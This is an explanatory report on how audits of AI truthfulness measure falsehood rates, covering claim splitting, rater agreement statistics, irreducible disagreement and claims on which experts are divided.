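# Contested, Vague and Partly True Claims in Audits of AI Truthfulness

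## How an audit turns AI statements into a falsehood rate

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes make false statements when they answer factual questions. An audit of a model's truthfulness estimates how often this happens. The auditor collects a sample of the model's answers and breaks them into single statements. Each statement the auditor sends for checking is a *claim*. People or other models, called *raters*, judge each claim, and the final label the audit gives it is its *verdict*. The *falsehood rate* is the share of the sampled claims with the verdict "false". AI companies publish a similar figure as a model's "hallucination rate" and use it to compare new models with old ones.

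### One answer on its way through an audit

When asked whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan, one language model replied that there is normally a fee and that the number to dial is 119. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) put this answer and 169 others through every stage of an audit. Their aim was to build a test set for automatic fact-checkers, which involves the same work.

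The researchers drew 85 questions at random from a set of 385 about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. Two models from a pool of eleven answered each question. Such questions invite errors, so the results are a poor guide to everyday use. OpenAI also chose an error-prone sample for the factuality tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied that model. The company used conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing errors, and it warns readers to expect much higher error rates there than in ordinary traffic.

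A language model then split the answers into claims of one proposition each, replacing pronouns and adding missing context so that every claim could be understood on its own. The 170 answers yielded 1,913 usable claims, about eleven per answer. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) describes three common tools that split answers differently: FActScore breaks biographies into atomic facts, SAFE adds a step that discards irrelevant claims, and VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims. When Amatya and colleagues filtered irrelevant claims out of long answers, the share of claims supported by the evidence fell by 4 to 15 percentage points.

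Niwa and colleagues then ran a web search for each claim and kept up to ten pages from a list of 1,397 approved domains, including government sites and newspapers. They left out two fact-checking sites, which might have given the raters a ready-made verdict. They also set a date for each judgment, because the answers to nearly half of the questions can change over time. Three professional raters read the question, the full answer and the pages, and each independently labelled the claim "Supported", "Refuted", "NotEnoughInfo" if the pages did not settle it, or "Unevaluable" if no evidence could. The claim about the ambulance fee received the final label "Refuted" because one page stated that ambulance users in Japan currently pay nothing. The three ratings of a claim together took nine minutes and cost about USD 7.50.

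When raters disagree, the auditor needs a rule for combining their labels. A majority vote takes the label that most raters chose. *Adjudication* sends the disagreement to another judge, usually a senior one. *ClimateCheck 2026* (Abu Ahmad, Upravitelev and colleagues, 2026) used both. Four raters labeled 958 social media claims about the climate by the disinformation narrative, if any, that each contained. A label stood if at least three raters chose it, which settled 83.2% of the claims. Two authors who had not served as raters adjudicated the rest, so about one label in six rested on the judgment of two people.

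Niwa and colleagues combined the raters' verdicts by a different rule. A rater who had found evidence overruled raters who had not, so one vote for "Refuted" outweighed two for "NotEnoughInfo". This makes sense when the other raters overlooked a page, but it also lets one rater's misreading decide the verdict. A claim was labelled "Unevaluable" only if all three raters chose that label. A majority vote settled direct conflicts between "Supported" and "Refuted", and two further raters discussed the 2% of claims that these rules left unresolved.

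The final count was 929 claims supported, 250 refuted, 559 without enough information and 175 unevaluable, which gives a falsehood rate of 250 in 1,913, or 13.1%. With the same labels, the rate rises to 21% if the auditor drops the claims that received neither a true nor a false verdict. If the auditor instead reports the share of claims not rated as supported, the figure is 51%.

Companies that audit their own models have another model do most of this work. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a grading model with web access looked for errors in answers to prompts typical of real ChatGPT use, and a claim with even a minor error counted as incorrect. OpenAI also reported the share of whole answers with at least one major error. Error rates per claim and per answer can change by different amounts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), that model's claims were 23% more likely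 to be correct than its predecessor's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims per answer.

### Claims that divide careful raters

Raters needed only one page to settle the ambulance claim. In this report, a *disputed claim* is any claim on which raters still disagree after reading the same pages with the same care.

A *contested claim* has a clear meaning, but informed experts disagree about whether it is true. One example is "Eating an egg every day raises the risk of heart disease", since nutrition researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the evidence.

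A *vague claim* applies a word with no sharp boundary to a borderline case. "Most households in this town own a car" is vague if 51% of them do, and plainly true if 90% do. Niwa and colleagues' guidelines include the example "The Japanese government allocates a large budget to scholarship programs for international students." Raters were to label it "Unevaluable", but to check it like any other claim if it gave the amount, 22.2 billion yen. An *underspecified claim* is also hard to judge, because it leaves out a detail on which its truth depends. For example, "The shops close on Sundays" is true in some towns and false in others.

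A *partly true claim* has a true part and a false part, or is accurate but leaves a false impression. "The museum is free and opens every day" is partly true of a free museum that closes on Mondays. An auditor can split that sentence into one true claim and one false claim. Splitting does not help with "Nobody has complained about this restaurant all year", which is accurate but misleading if the restaurant opened yesterday.

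Auditors have four ways of labelling such claims:

- Forced true-or-false verdicts make the rater pick one of two labels, whatever doubts remain.
- A graded scale adds steps in between, such as "mostly true".
- An *abstention category*, such as "not enough information", withholds the true-or-false verdict.
- An auditor can also keep the spread of ratings as data, and record that 60% of raters chose "false" instead of recording "false".

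The choice affects many claims. In the Japanese data, 38% of claims ended in one of the two abstention categories. A lack of pages to read was seldom the reason, since the raters had more than nine per claim on average.

### Measuring how far raters agree

Auditors usually publish a measure of agreement between raters as evidence that the verdicts are sound. The plain percentage of matching labels is a poor guide when one label dominates. Two raters who write "true" beside almost every claim will match almost every time, even if neither has read a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. For two raters,

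κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of claims on which they agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each handed out labels at random in his or her usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would give.

Suppose that two raters judge 1,000 claims, that each marks 20 of them false, and that they share 10 of these.

| | Rater B: false | Rater B: true | Total |
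|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: false | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Rater A: true | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

They agree on 980 claims, so pₒ is 0.98. By chance, both would say "true" on 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604 of the claims and "false" on 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, so pₑ is 0.9608. Kappa is then 0.0192 / 0.0392, or about 0.49.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters. To calculate it, auditors divide the disagreement among ratings of the same claim by the disagreement they would expect if all the ratings were shuffled across all the claims, then subtract the result from 1. Alpha can be calculated even when some raters skipped some claims, and on a graded scale it can count small disagreements less than large ones.

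Kappa is low in the example because the label "false" is rare. If each rater had marked 500 claims false and they had again disagreed on 20, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.96. With only 20 marks each, chance agreement is already 96%. That leaves less than four percentage points for the raters to improve on chance, and the 20 disagreements remove about half of that. Alpha behaves the same way. In *From Articles to Premises* (2026), two raters with a background in fact-checking judged whether extracted pieces of evidence made sense on their own. On one batch of 100, they agreed 87% of the time, but alpha was only 0.255 because one label made up most of both raters' judgments. On another batch, they agreed slightly less often, 83.5% of the time, but alpha was 0.474.

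Abu Ahmad and colleagues call this the prevalence paradox, and warn that it can make kappa and alpha misleadingly low for rare labels. As a supplement they report *positive agreement*, which ignores the claims that neither rater marked:

positive agreement = 2a / (2a + b)

Here a is the number of claims that both raters marked, and b is the number that only one rater marked. In the example of 1,000 claims, the formula gives 20 / 40, or 0.50.

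That is almost the same as kappa, and the climate data show the same pattern. For the narrative that warming is a natural cycle, which made up about 5% of the labels, kappa was 0.56 and positive agreement 0.58. The two differed much only for the common label "no disinformation", where kappa was 0.72 and positive agreement 0.92. The rarer a label is, the closer kappa comes to positive agreement, so kappa for a rare "false" label is roughly the probability that when one rater marks a claim false, the other does too. A low value is therefore hard to dismiss as a statistical quirk. Rare labels can also have a high kappa, as when the climate raters reached 0.79 on the narrative that sea level rise is exaggerated, which had a prevalence of 1.6%. Pooling labels can hide low agreement on some of them. The pooled alpha was 0.785, but the common label dominated that figure, and the prevalence-weighted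 average of the separate alphas was 0.651.

An audit of a good model is in this position because "false" is the rare label and the only one the falsehood rate counts. In the example, the two raters agree on only half of each other's false verdicts, even though their overall agreement is 98%.

### When one claim in a hundred is false

Two good raters could easily produce the table above. Suppose 10 of 1,000 claims are false, and each rater independently misjudges one claim in a hundred. Each rater finds nearly all of the 10 false claims but also marks about 10 of the 990 true ones as false. Both then report a falsehood rate of about 2%, twice the real rate, although each is right 99% of the time.

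A few extra raters are enough to correct such slips. Two people seldom slip on the same claim, so with three raters and a majority vote, fewer than one wrong mark remains on average. Extra raters do not settle disputed claims. If half of all competent raters would call a claim false, the vote is equally likely to go either way, whether there are three raters or thirty-one.

Some reported rates are already near 1%. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows 4.5% incorrect claims for the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, compared with 12.7% for the older model o3. Four months after GPT-5's release, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported rates below 1% for GPT-5.2 with web browsing in each of five domains, including law and finance.

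Raters agree far less often than that. When OpenAI had people check its grading model for the GPT-5 audit, they agreed with it on 75% of claims. Many of the disagreements were probably human mistakes, since OpenAI inspected them and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. But even if nine-tenths were human mistakes, the remaining tenth would amount to 2.5% of the claims checked, more than the entire falsehood rate reported for GPT-5.2. People do not agree with each other much more often. In a test for *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), two graduate students labelled the factuality of 200 claims and agreed on 73%, while a model agreed with each of them on about 77%.

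The central difficulty in auditing an accurate model is that even a small share of disputed claims can outnumber the plain falsehoods. If 10 claims in 1,000 are plainly false and another 30 are disputed, the falsehood rate can be anywhere from 1% to 4%, depending on how the auditor labels the 30. A larger sample reduces only the sampling error, not the uncertainty from labeling. For 10 false claims in 1,000, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.5% to 1.8%.

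Readers of published rates often cannot work out even the sampling error. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) traced how the hallucination rate on GPT-6 Astra's launch page went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2% in little more than a day. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version and the test run. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card did not give the number of test items. A company may want to show that its new model has an error rate of 1%, half the old model's 2%. In a sample of 1,000 claims from each model, that is a difference of ten claims, and the treatment of 30 disputed claims can create or erase it.

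## When rater disagreement is a mistake and when it lasts

When raters in an audit disagree on a claim, the claim itself may not be disputed. One rater may have skipped a line or never seen the page that settles the matter. *Irreducible disagreement* is what remains when raters have the same evidence and instructions and have corrected their mistakes.

To put a number on it, suppose that all competent raters read the same pages under the same instructions and keep checking until they stand by a verdict. If a share p of them settles on "false" and the rest on "true", two raters picked at random will disagree with probability

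2p(1 − p)

This is zero when everyone settles on the same verdict, and 50% when the raters split evenly.

First ratings also contain slips. Suppose each rater writes down the wrong label 5% of the time. On a claim that all raters would eventually call true, two raters then disagree 9.5% of the time, and correcting the slips removes all of that disagreement. On a claim that 30% of raters would eventually call false, two raters disagree 43.5% of the time, and correcting the slips lowers the rate only to 42%. An auditor who has one "true" and one "false" for a claim needs further tests to tell which case it is.

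### Five sources of disagreement and their tests

Raters could disagree about the claim "The new bus line has shortened the trip to work for most commuters" for at least five reasons, each with its own test.

| Source of disagreement | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Slip of attention | One rater reads "shortened" as "lengthened" | The same person rates the claim again |
| Missing evidence | Only one rater has found the city's travel survey | All raters get the same evidence |
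| Different readings | "The trip" may mean the time on the bus or the time from door to door | Raters judge a rewritten claim for each reading |
| Different strictness | One rater counts a saving of ten seconds and another does not | The instructions state a cut-off |
| Different weighing | Two surveys conflict, and raters trust different ones | Raters discuss their reasons |

Disagreement is irreducible only if it remains after raters have corrected their slips and seen the same evidence. This rules out the first two sources, but the other three can produce irreducible disagreement wherever the instructions leave the matter open.

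In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four raters label each of 500 pairs of sentences and write a one-sentence reason for every label. The raters assumed that the first sentence was true and judged whether the second was then true, false or neither. This task, called natural language inference, resembles checking a claim against a source. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each of the 1,933 reasons made sense, without knowing who had written it. The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who had given it now rejected their own reason. In one pair, the first sentence put the price of a newspaper insert at as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the second said it could cost as much as $5. One rater had labelled the second sentence true, apparently after reading cents as dollars, and later rejected that reason.

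By this standard, 37.6% of the pairs contained an error. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 once the researchers removed labels that raters had given and later rejected. But the average number of different labels per pair fell only from 1.76 to 1.50, so much of the variation remained. Both the errors and the variation are probably more common here than in an ordinary sample, because the pairs came from a collection on which earlier raters had disagreed. The raters also saw each other's reasons in the second round, so some may have changed their minds because of a good argument rather than because they noticed a mistake.

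Raters sometimes change a verdict because the case is borderline, not because they are correcting a slip. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had an expert label the episodes of three Sumerian myths three times, with five weeks to ten months between rounds. The expert had designed the labels, yet agreement between rounds had a kappa of only 0.17 to 0.29. Those labels had no correct answer, but raters also contradict themselves where one exists. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same borderline breast biopsies twice and repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time. A third rating can help tell slips from borderline cases, because a rater who has corrected a slip should keep the new verdict, while one who finds the case borderline may well switch back.

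Borgohain and Mariathas's data suggest that missing information divides physicians more than open medical questions do. In HealthBench, physicians judge whether an AI model's answer to a health question meets a given criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. In a separate exercise, physicians had sorted some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty in them. The disagreement rate was 28.0% for questions that lacked context or had ambiguous wording, 13.4% for questions where the only uncertainty was in medicine itself, and 13.2% for questions with no uncertainty. However, these physicians were judging answers, not the truth of single claims. They may agree that an answer should admit that the evidence is unsettled and still disagree about what the evidence shows. The categories also explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

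To test for different readings, the auditor of the bus claim would ask raters to judge one version about time on the bus and another about time from door to door. If they agree on both, their original disagreement was about what the sentence meant, not about the buses. The audit still needs a verdict on the original sentence, because that is what the model wrote. Ambiguity of this sort is common. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) examines 300 labels for how two pieces of text relate to each other and attributes 31% of them to disagreement from ambiguity in the text itself. Raters can also agree on an ambiguous item. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) describes a case in which 82 of 100 raters took technological advancement to imply advancement in electronics, although there are other kinds of technology.

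Strict raters can be detected because they mark claims false more often than their colleagues do across the whole sample. In HealthBench, differences in physicians' overall strictness account for only 2.4% of the variation in their labels. Nearly 82% of the variation remains unexplained after Borgohain and Mariathas allow for the physician and the criterion. No physician judged the same case twice, so the researchers could not tell how much of that remainder was inconsistency and how much was lasting differences of judgment about particular cases.

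Discussion removes some disagreement but usually not most of it. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) had people rate the similarity of words and the toxicity of online comments, then discuss the items that divided them. Guidelines based on those discussions cut disagreement on the most divided tenth of items by 22.2% for word similarity and 11.2% for toxicity. To reduce individual raters' doubt about an item, Chen and Zhang gave them extra context. This reduced doubt by 21% to 26% on the most ambiguous tenth of items, but adding context to every item raised disagreement between raters by 2% to 4%. An auditor therefore needs some idea of whether raters disagree with each other or are individually unsure before choosing a remedy.

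### Specialists and planted errors

Even specialists' mistakes can cause a great deal of disagreement. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD students who had published in fields such as public health and control theory. Each student wrote research questions in their own area, and AI agents searched the literature and wrote long reports in reply. The students then chose the three reports they felt most confident checking.

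About a quarter of the claims the students checked were hidden test claims, whose answers the researchers already knew. The final test set had 143 of them. The researchers made 120 by planting an error in a real sentence from a report, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualifier. The other 23 were narrow claims that the cited source clearly supported. The students knew there was a hidden test and that they had to pass it to get full pay.

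Working alone, the students judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%). Only 23 of the claims were true, so in at least 33 of their 56 mistakes, the students missed a planted error. A rater who called every hidden claim unsupported would have scored 84%.

The researchers then had the students revise their labels through a procedure called *audit-then-score*:

1. An expert labels the claims. These labels are the first version of the benchmark, the set of answers that the researchers will use to score AI fact-checkers.
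2. A challenger, here an AI agent that searches the literature, checks the same claims and gives a verdict and a reason for each.
3. Where the challenger's verdict differs from the current label, the challenger submits its verdict and evidence as a proposed correction.
4. An auditor compares the reasons on both sides and accepts the correction only if its evidence is stronger. In this experiment, the auditor was the expert who had labelled the claim.
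5. The accepted corrections go into a new version of the benchmark, and only then do the researchers score the challenger against it.

The students worked alone in the first round, then audited a new and stronger challenger in each of the next three. Their accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. The three audits together took about a third of the students' total working time.

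The students did more than copy the agents. In the first audit, the agent was right about 73% of the hidden claims, and the students reached 80.4% with its help. Students accepted the agent's correction four times out of five when they had been wrong and it was right, and they kept their answer about five times out of six when they had been right and it was wrong. On another 11% of the claims both were wrong, and the audit corrected none of these.

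The original errors were probably mistakes rather than differences of opinion, because the students confirmed 99.3% of the answers when the researchers later revealed the hidden claims and explained how they had made them. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra time the students spent on the same claims rather than from the agents' evidence.

Each student checked different reports, so *DeepFact* does not measure disagreement between experts directly, but we can calculate how much disagreement such mistakes could cause. Two raters who are each right 60.8% of the time, and who make their mistakes independently, would disagree on up to 48% of claims even if every claim had a clear answer. At 90.9% accuracy, the figure falls to 17%. An auditor who assumed that all first-round disagreement was irreducible could therefore be badly wrong.

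The experiment cannot show how much disagreement lasts. The researchers chose the hidden claims because they had clear answers, which excluded claims that divide informed experts, so the 9.1% of labels still wrong at the end were also mistakes. The ordinary claims in the reports have no answer key. When the students rechecked these about a month later, with the agents' reasons in view, they gave the same verdict 92.7% of the time. That measures each student's consistency, and a second expert might still have disagreed. A second expert is not always a good check either, because Huang and colleagues found in a pilot that experts from a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first one, which raises agreement without making the verdicts more accurate. The test set covers 15 reports at three per student, which implies a sample of only five students.

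### Disagreement that survives more ratings

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, looked for lasting disagreement by collecting far more ratings than an audit normally would. They had 50 people rate each of 500 sentence pairs from five natural language inference datasets, using a slider to show how likely the second sentence was to be true if the first was true. After removing unreliable raters and pairs with too few ratings, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. They rescaled each person's scores to the same average and spread so that a generally strict rater would not look like a dissenter.

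If raters differ only because of noise, their scores for a pair should form a single bell curve around the true answer. If they fall into camps, a combination of several curves should fit better. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted both models to most of the ratings and tested how well each predicted ten ratings they had set aside. Most pairs needed only one curve, but in 20% of pairs a second curve had more than a fifth of the weight. For instance, raters split over whether swatting something means hitting it forcefully. The extra curves generally improved predictions of the ratings set aside, which would not happen if they reflected only noise.

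Pavlick and Kwiatkowski expected raters to agree more when given more context, and tested this with a new set of items based on 300 word pairs. Some raters saw only the two words, some saw them in sentences, and some also saw a full paragraph. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. The researchers accept that fatigue from reading long texts may explain part of the increase. But fatigue should scatter ratings at random, not divide raters into camps, and the evidence for camps was about twice as strong with sentences as with words alone, though it did not grow further with paragraphs.

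This result seems to conflict with HealthBench, where raters disagreed more when context was missing. The likely explanation is that context such as a patient's age can settle a medical question, whereas a paragraph about boating on a canal mostly gives raters more to interpret.

The experiment shows that a large crowd can remain split on a simple question about a short text, but its 20% figure should not be applied to audits of truthfulness. The raters were judging what one sentence implies about another. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also deliberately kept the instructions short to get natural judgments, and stricter instructions might have brought some of the camps into agreement.

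### Confident contradiction between language models

Re-rating and discussion are expensive, so it would be useful if we could distinguish ambiguity from error from the pattern of labels alone. Rhodes (2026) argues in *Not Self-Decidable* that we can. He had four language models sort conditions from rules into those that a fixed procedure can check, such as whether a firm keeps its logs for 24 months, and those that need judgment, such as whether a disclosure is adequate. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, with kappas of 0.92 to 0.99, but kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50 on 231 conditions from the EU's AI Act and from guidance by the US financial regulator FINRA.

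According to Rhodes, the models should all be uncertain about a truly ambiguous condition. Instead, they gave definite and opposite answers, and each tended to favor one answer. GPT-4o called 41 of the 231 conditions checkable, while Llama called 145 checkable. Some models also contradicted themselves when Rhodes reworded a condition neutrally. GPT-4o did so for 44% of the contested conditions, compared with 7% of the clear ones. He concludes that the disagreement comes from unreliable models, not ambiguous conditions.

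The main weakness of the argument is that the instructions did not allow the models to hedge. Even an undecided model had to give a definite label, so the labels could not have shown shared uncertainty. Different strictness would also produce opposite leanings. Llama accepted 145 conditions, including 39 of the 41 that GPT-4o accepted, as if the two models had ranked the conditions similarly but applied different thresholds. GPT-4o was more lenient than Llama on a separate set of rules for an AI agent, so neither model is always the stricter one.

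When a sentence is ambiguous, people may each settle on a different answer instead of all being unsure. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), raters could choose several labels for a sentence pair, but they chose only one in 83% of responses. Most of the variation was between raters who each gave a clear answer. If people confidently contradict each other on ambiguous sentences, then finding the same pattern in language models does not rule out ambiguity.

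The self-contradictions are stronger evidence of a mistake, since a neutral change of wording should not change the verdict. But a rater may also waver because the case is borderline, as the pathologists did. In the same test, Llama reversed itself more often on clear conditions (27%) than on contested ones (20%).

Rhodes also tested clearer instructions, and the results give auditors reason to be cautious about relying on them. When the instructions included a step-by-step procedure and worked examples, the share of AI Act conditions on which the models disagreed fell from 65% to 34%. Across both sets of regulatory text, the models now agreed on 71 conditions that had previously divided them, but they were right on only 57.7% of these, compared with 88.8% of the conditions on which they had agreed from the start. With a different set of equally correct examples, they were right on 75.9%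 of the conditions on which they newly agreed. These accuracy figures are rough because a language model produced the answer key. Still, they suggest that instructions can lead raters to agree on wrong answers, and that a disagreement can disappear even if it wasn't a mistake.

Rhodes accepts that some of the conditions are truly grey. A better version of his test would let each model state a probability. If two models both answer "about 50%", they share the uncertainty. If one answers 95% and the other 5%, they confidently contradict each other, but neither has necessarily made a careless mistake, since experts on opposite sides of a scientific dispute can be just as confident.

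### Irreducible under a given protocol

Some researchers would object to the word "irreducible". Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that every set of supposedly true labels depends on human choices about sources, categories and raters, and that other choices would have given other labels. In one of their examples, a model sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy, and into five broader types with 92% accuracy. Merging labels can also reduce disagreement between raters, because it ends every dispute over which of the merged labels applies. New knowledge can end a dispute too, so on this view an auditor who calls disagreement irreducible has only stopped looking for ways to resolve it. Chen and Zhang mention the criticism that uncertainty which once looked irreducible may turn out to come from an undiscovered factor.

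The objection is right that disagreement is irreducible only relative to a protocol, meaning the evidence, the instructions and the pool of raters. But a measurement can be sound even if it depends on conditions. Water's boiling point depends on air pressure, but it is fixed at a given pressure. Similarly, an auditor might report that 30% of cardiologists still rate a claim false after reading the same 12 trials under the same guidelines. Another auditor can repeat that test, and a new trial five years later would not make the report wrong. The auditor also has to publish a falsehood rate now, using the available evidence.

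A harder objection to answer is that an auditor can always find a protocol that makes disagreement vanish. A *tie-break rule*, which tells raters what verdict to give when more than one is reasonable, can do this in one sentence, such as "If in doubt, answer 'true'." The labels then match, but the raters have learned nothing new about the claim. Supplying a missing date or an overlooked survey is different, because it gives raters a reason to change their minds. Some instructions fall in between. A guideline that "most" means more than half settles what the raters will count as true, but the reader of the original answer may have understood the word differently.

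Few auditors can run all five tests on every claim, but they can run them on a random sample of the claims their raters disagree on. Suppose raters disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 claims, and the tests settle 35 of 50 claims sampled from those 1,000. The other 15 are 30% of the sample, so the best estimate is that 300 of the 1,000 disagreements are irreducible under that protocol, with a 95% confidence interval from about 190 to 440.

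## Claims on which experts are divided

When raters still disagree after reading the same evidence, experts in the field may be divided too. A claim is contested if it meets three conditions. First, its meaning is clear enough that both sides are arguing about the same thing. Second, some evidence bears on it. Third, among experts who know the current evidence, a substantial share think it is true and a substantial share think it is false.

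"Substantial" has no natural threshold, so an auditor has to choose one and publish it. If the minimum is 20% of experts on each side, a claim that splits them 75 to 25 is contested, but one that splits them 95 to 5 is not. If nearly all experts answer "uncertain", they agree that the question is open, so the claim is closer to unknown than to contested.

| Kind of claim | Example | What experts think |
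|---|---|---|
| Contested | "Eating an egg every day raises the risk of heart disease" | Some think it true, others false |
| Unknown | "Cleopatra was left-handed" | Nobody has evidence either way |
| Outdated | "Human body cells have 48 chromosomes" | Biologists taught this until 1956, when a better count gave 46 |
| Settled, but disputed by non-experts | "Recent global warming is mostly natural" | Climate scientists reject it |

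The last two examples are false, no matter how many people still believe them. An outdated claim can look contested if the raters' evidence includes old pages. *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that finds passages in two documents that agree or conflict, then has a language model explain how they affect its confidence in a claim. The tool could point an auditor to possible contested claims, but a conflict between two pages may only mean that one of them is older than the study that settled the question.

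### Cases from medicine, economics and history

The egg claim has plenty of evidence on both sides. A 2019 analysis in the medical journal *JAMA* pooled data from six groups of Americans and linked eating more eggs to more heart disease. A 2020 analysis of three other American groups in *The BMJ* found no link for people who ate up to one egg a day. Both studies recorded what people chose to eat, so neither could fully separate the effect of eggs from that of the rest of the diet. Two conflicting studies do not show how many nutrition researchers hold each view, so checking the third condition requires a survey.

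In 2013, the University of Chicago asked a panel of prominent economists whether raising the US federal minimum wage to $9 an hour would make it "noticeably harder" for low-skilled workers to find jobs. About a third agreed, about a third disagreed, and the rest were uncertain or gave no opinion. This split easily meets the third condition, but the word "noticeably" makes it doubtful that the first is met. Two economists who both expect 1% of these jobs to disappear could give opposite answers. If the auditor asked each economist for a percentage instead, the split might shrink.

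Historians disagree about whether Japan surrendered in 1945 mainly because of the atomic bombs. Some give more weight to the Soviet declaration of war, which came between the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They work from largely the same documents, but the answer depends on what Japan's leaders would have done if one of these events had not happened. No experiment can test that, whereas a large trial could in principle settle the question about eggs. Both claims count as contested, because the definition does not require a dispute to be permanent. Here too, the wording contributes to the disagreement, because a historian who thinks that the bombings and the Soviet declaration were both necessary may reject the word "mainly".

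### What an auditor can infer from a split

Philosophers have debated what people should believe when someone equally qualified disagrees with them. They call two people *epistemic peers* on a question if both are equally likely to answer it correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) lists factors that affect this likelihood, including ability, evidence, background knowledge, time spent and bias. Peers can differ on these factors as long as the differences cancel out.

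The philosopher David Christensen gives the example of two friends, equally good at arithmetic, who divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates a share of $43 and the other $45. It seems neither should stay confident before they check. *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* (Weatherson, 2013) defines the *equal weight view* as holding that each should move halfway towards the other's degree of belief. On this view, if Ann is 90% sure of a claim and Ben is 30% sure, both should end up 60% sure.

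Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends this view by arguing that denying it leads to an absurd result:

1. Suppose Ann may give her own opinion more weight than Ben's, although she considers him a peer.
2. Whenever they disagree, she may then conclude that Ben probably made the mistake.
3. After a hundred disagreements, she can conclude that Ben makes most of the mistakes and that she is the better judge.
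4. But she has not checked a single answer, so she has no right to that conclusion.

Christensen adds a principle of independence. When Ann judges which of them made a mistake, she must not rely on the reasoning that Ben disputes, because that would assume what she is trying to find out.

Thomas Kelly objects that the equal weight view ignores evidence. What it is reasonable to believe depends on all of a person's evidence, and a peer's opinion is only part of it. If Ann weighed the medical trials correctly and Ben misjudged them, the trials still support her conclusion after she learns that he disagrees. Yet under the equal weight view, both should move halfway toward the other's position, regardless of what the trials show. Kelly concludes that someone who judged the evidence correctly may keep their view, or at least move less than halfway. But Ben also believes he judged the evidence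 correctly, so this advice does not help either of them find out who should move.

The equal weight view seems to require people to suspend judgment on almost every interesting question, since intelligent friends disagree about most of them. Elga replies that it does not, because in large moral or political disputes the two sides usually disagree about so many related questions that neither has reason to count the other as a peer. Weatherson objects that not all philosophers accept the equal weight view, so anyone who believes it must become less confident in it.

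Unlike Ann and Ben, auditors usually cannot weigh the trials themselves. Kelly's argument may justify a cardiologist in holding firm, but an outsider cannot use it to decide which cardiologist to believe. A verdict of "true" or "false" therefore has little support unless the auditor has a reason to think one side is better placed, such as knowledge of a newer trial.

The share of experts on each side is also not the probability that the claim is true. Suppose ten experts are each right 70% of the time, their judgments are independent, and the claim was as likely true as false beforehand. If seven say "true" and three say "false", the odds in favour of "true" are

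(0.7 / 0.3)⁷⁻³ ≈ 30 to 1

or about 97%. But if the seven all repeat the view of one influential teacher, they count as a single judgment against three, and the probability falls to about 16%. Real experts fall somewhere between these extremes, which is why 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Disagreement* (2018) warns that it is hard to say how the numbers should count.

If two experts disagree on 20 of 100 true-or-false claims, one of them must be wrong each time, so an auditor can conclude that at least one expert is wrong on 10 or more. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) argues that researchers should report limits of this kind whenever disagreeing experts set an answer key. The reasoning assumes that every claim has a correct answer, and it does not show which expert erred or reveal errors that both share.

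### Finding out whether experts are divided

A survey is the most direct method, but its result depends on who is asked and which answers they can choose. It should sample people who publish on the question and include "uncertain" as an option. Without that option, a field full of undecided experts can look divided. Experts can also lack the knowledge to decide. When Huang and colleagues had experts adjudicate 17 disputed labels from a set of scientific claims, seven stayed unresolved because the experts were not confident enough.

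Scattered mistakes can also look like a split among experts. For *ChemExplain* (2026), a test of chemical reasoning, eight chemists answered 600 multiple-choice questions. On average they chose the official answer 73.3% of the time, but at least five of the eight chose it on 94% of the questions. If a second answer were equally good, the chemists who missed the official one should have converged on it. Two or three chemists missed the official answer on 414 questions, and on 77.5% of these they chose different wrong answers, which suggests individual errors. Some of the remaining matches are probably coincidence, since two people guessing among four wrong answers would match a quarter of the time.

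This check does not work directly on true-or-false claims, because everyone who rejects "true" must choose "false". An auditor could instead ask the dissenters what they think is correct and why. If five cardiologists reject a claim because of the same trial, they probably represent a real position in the field. If they give five unrelated reasons, some may have made mistakes.

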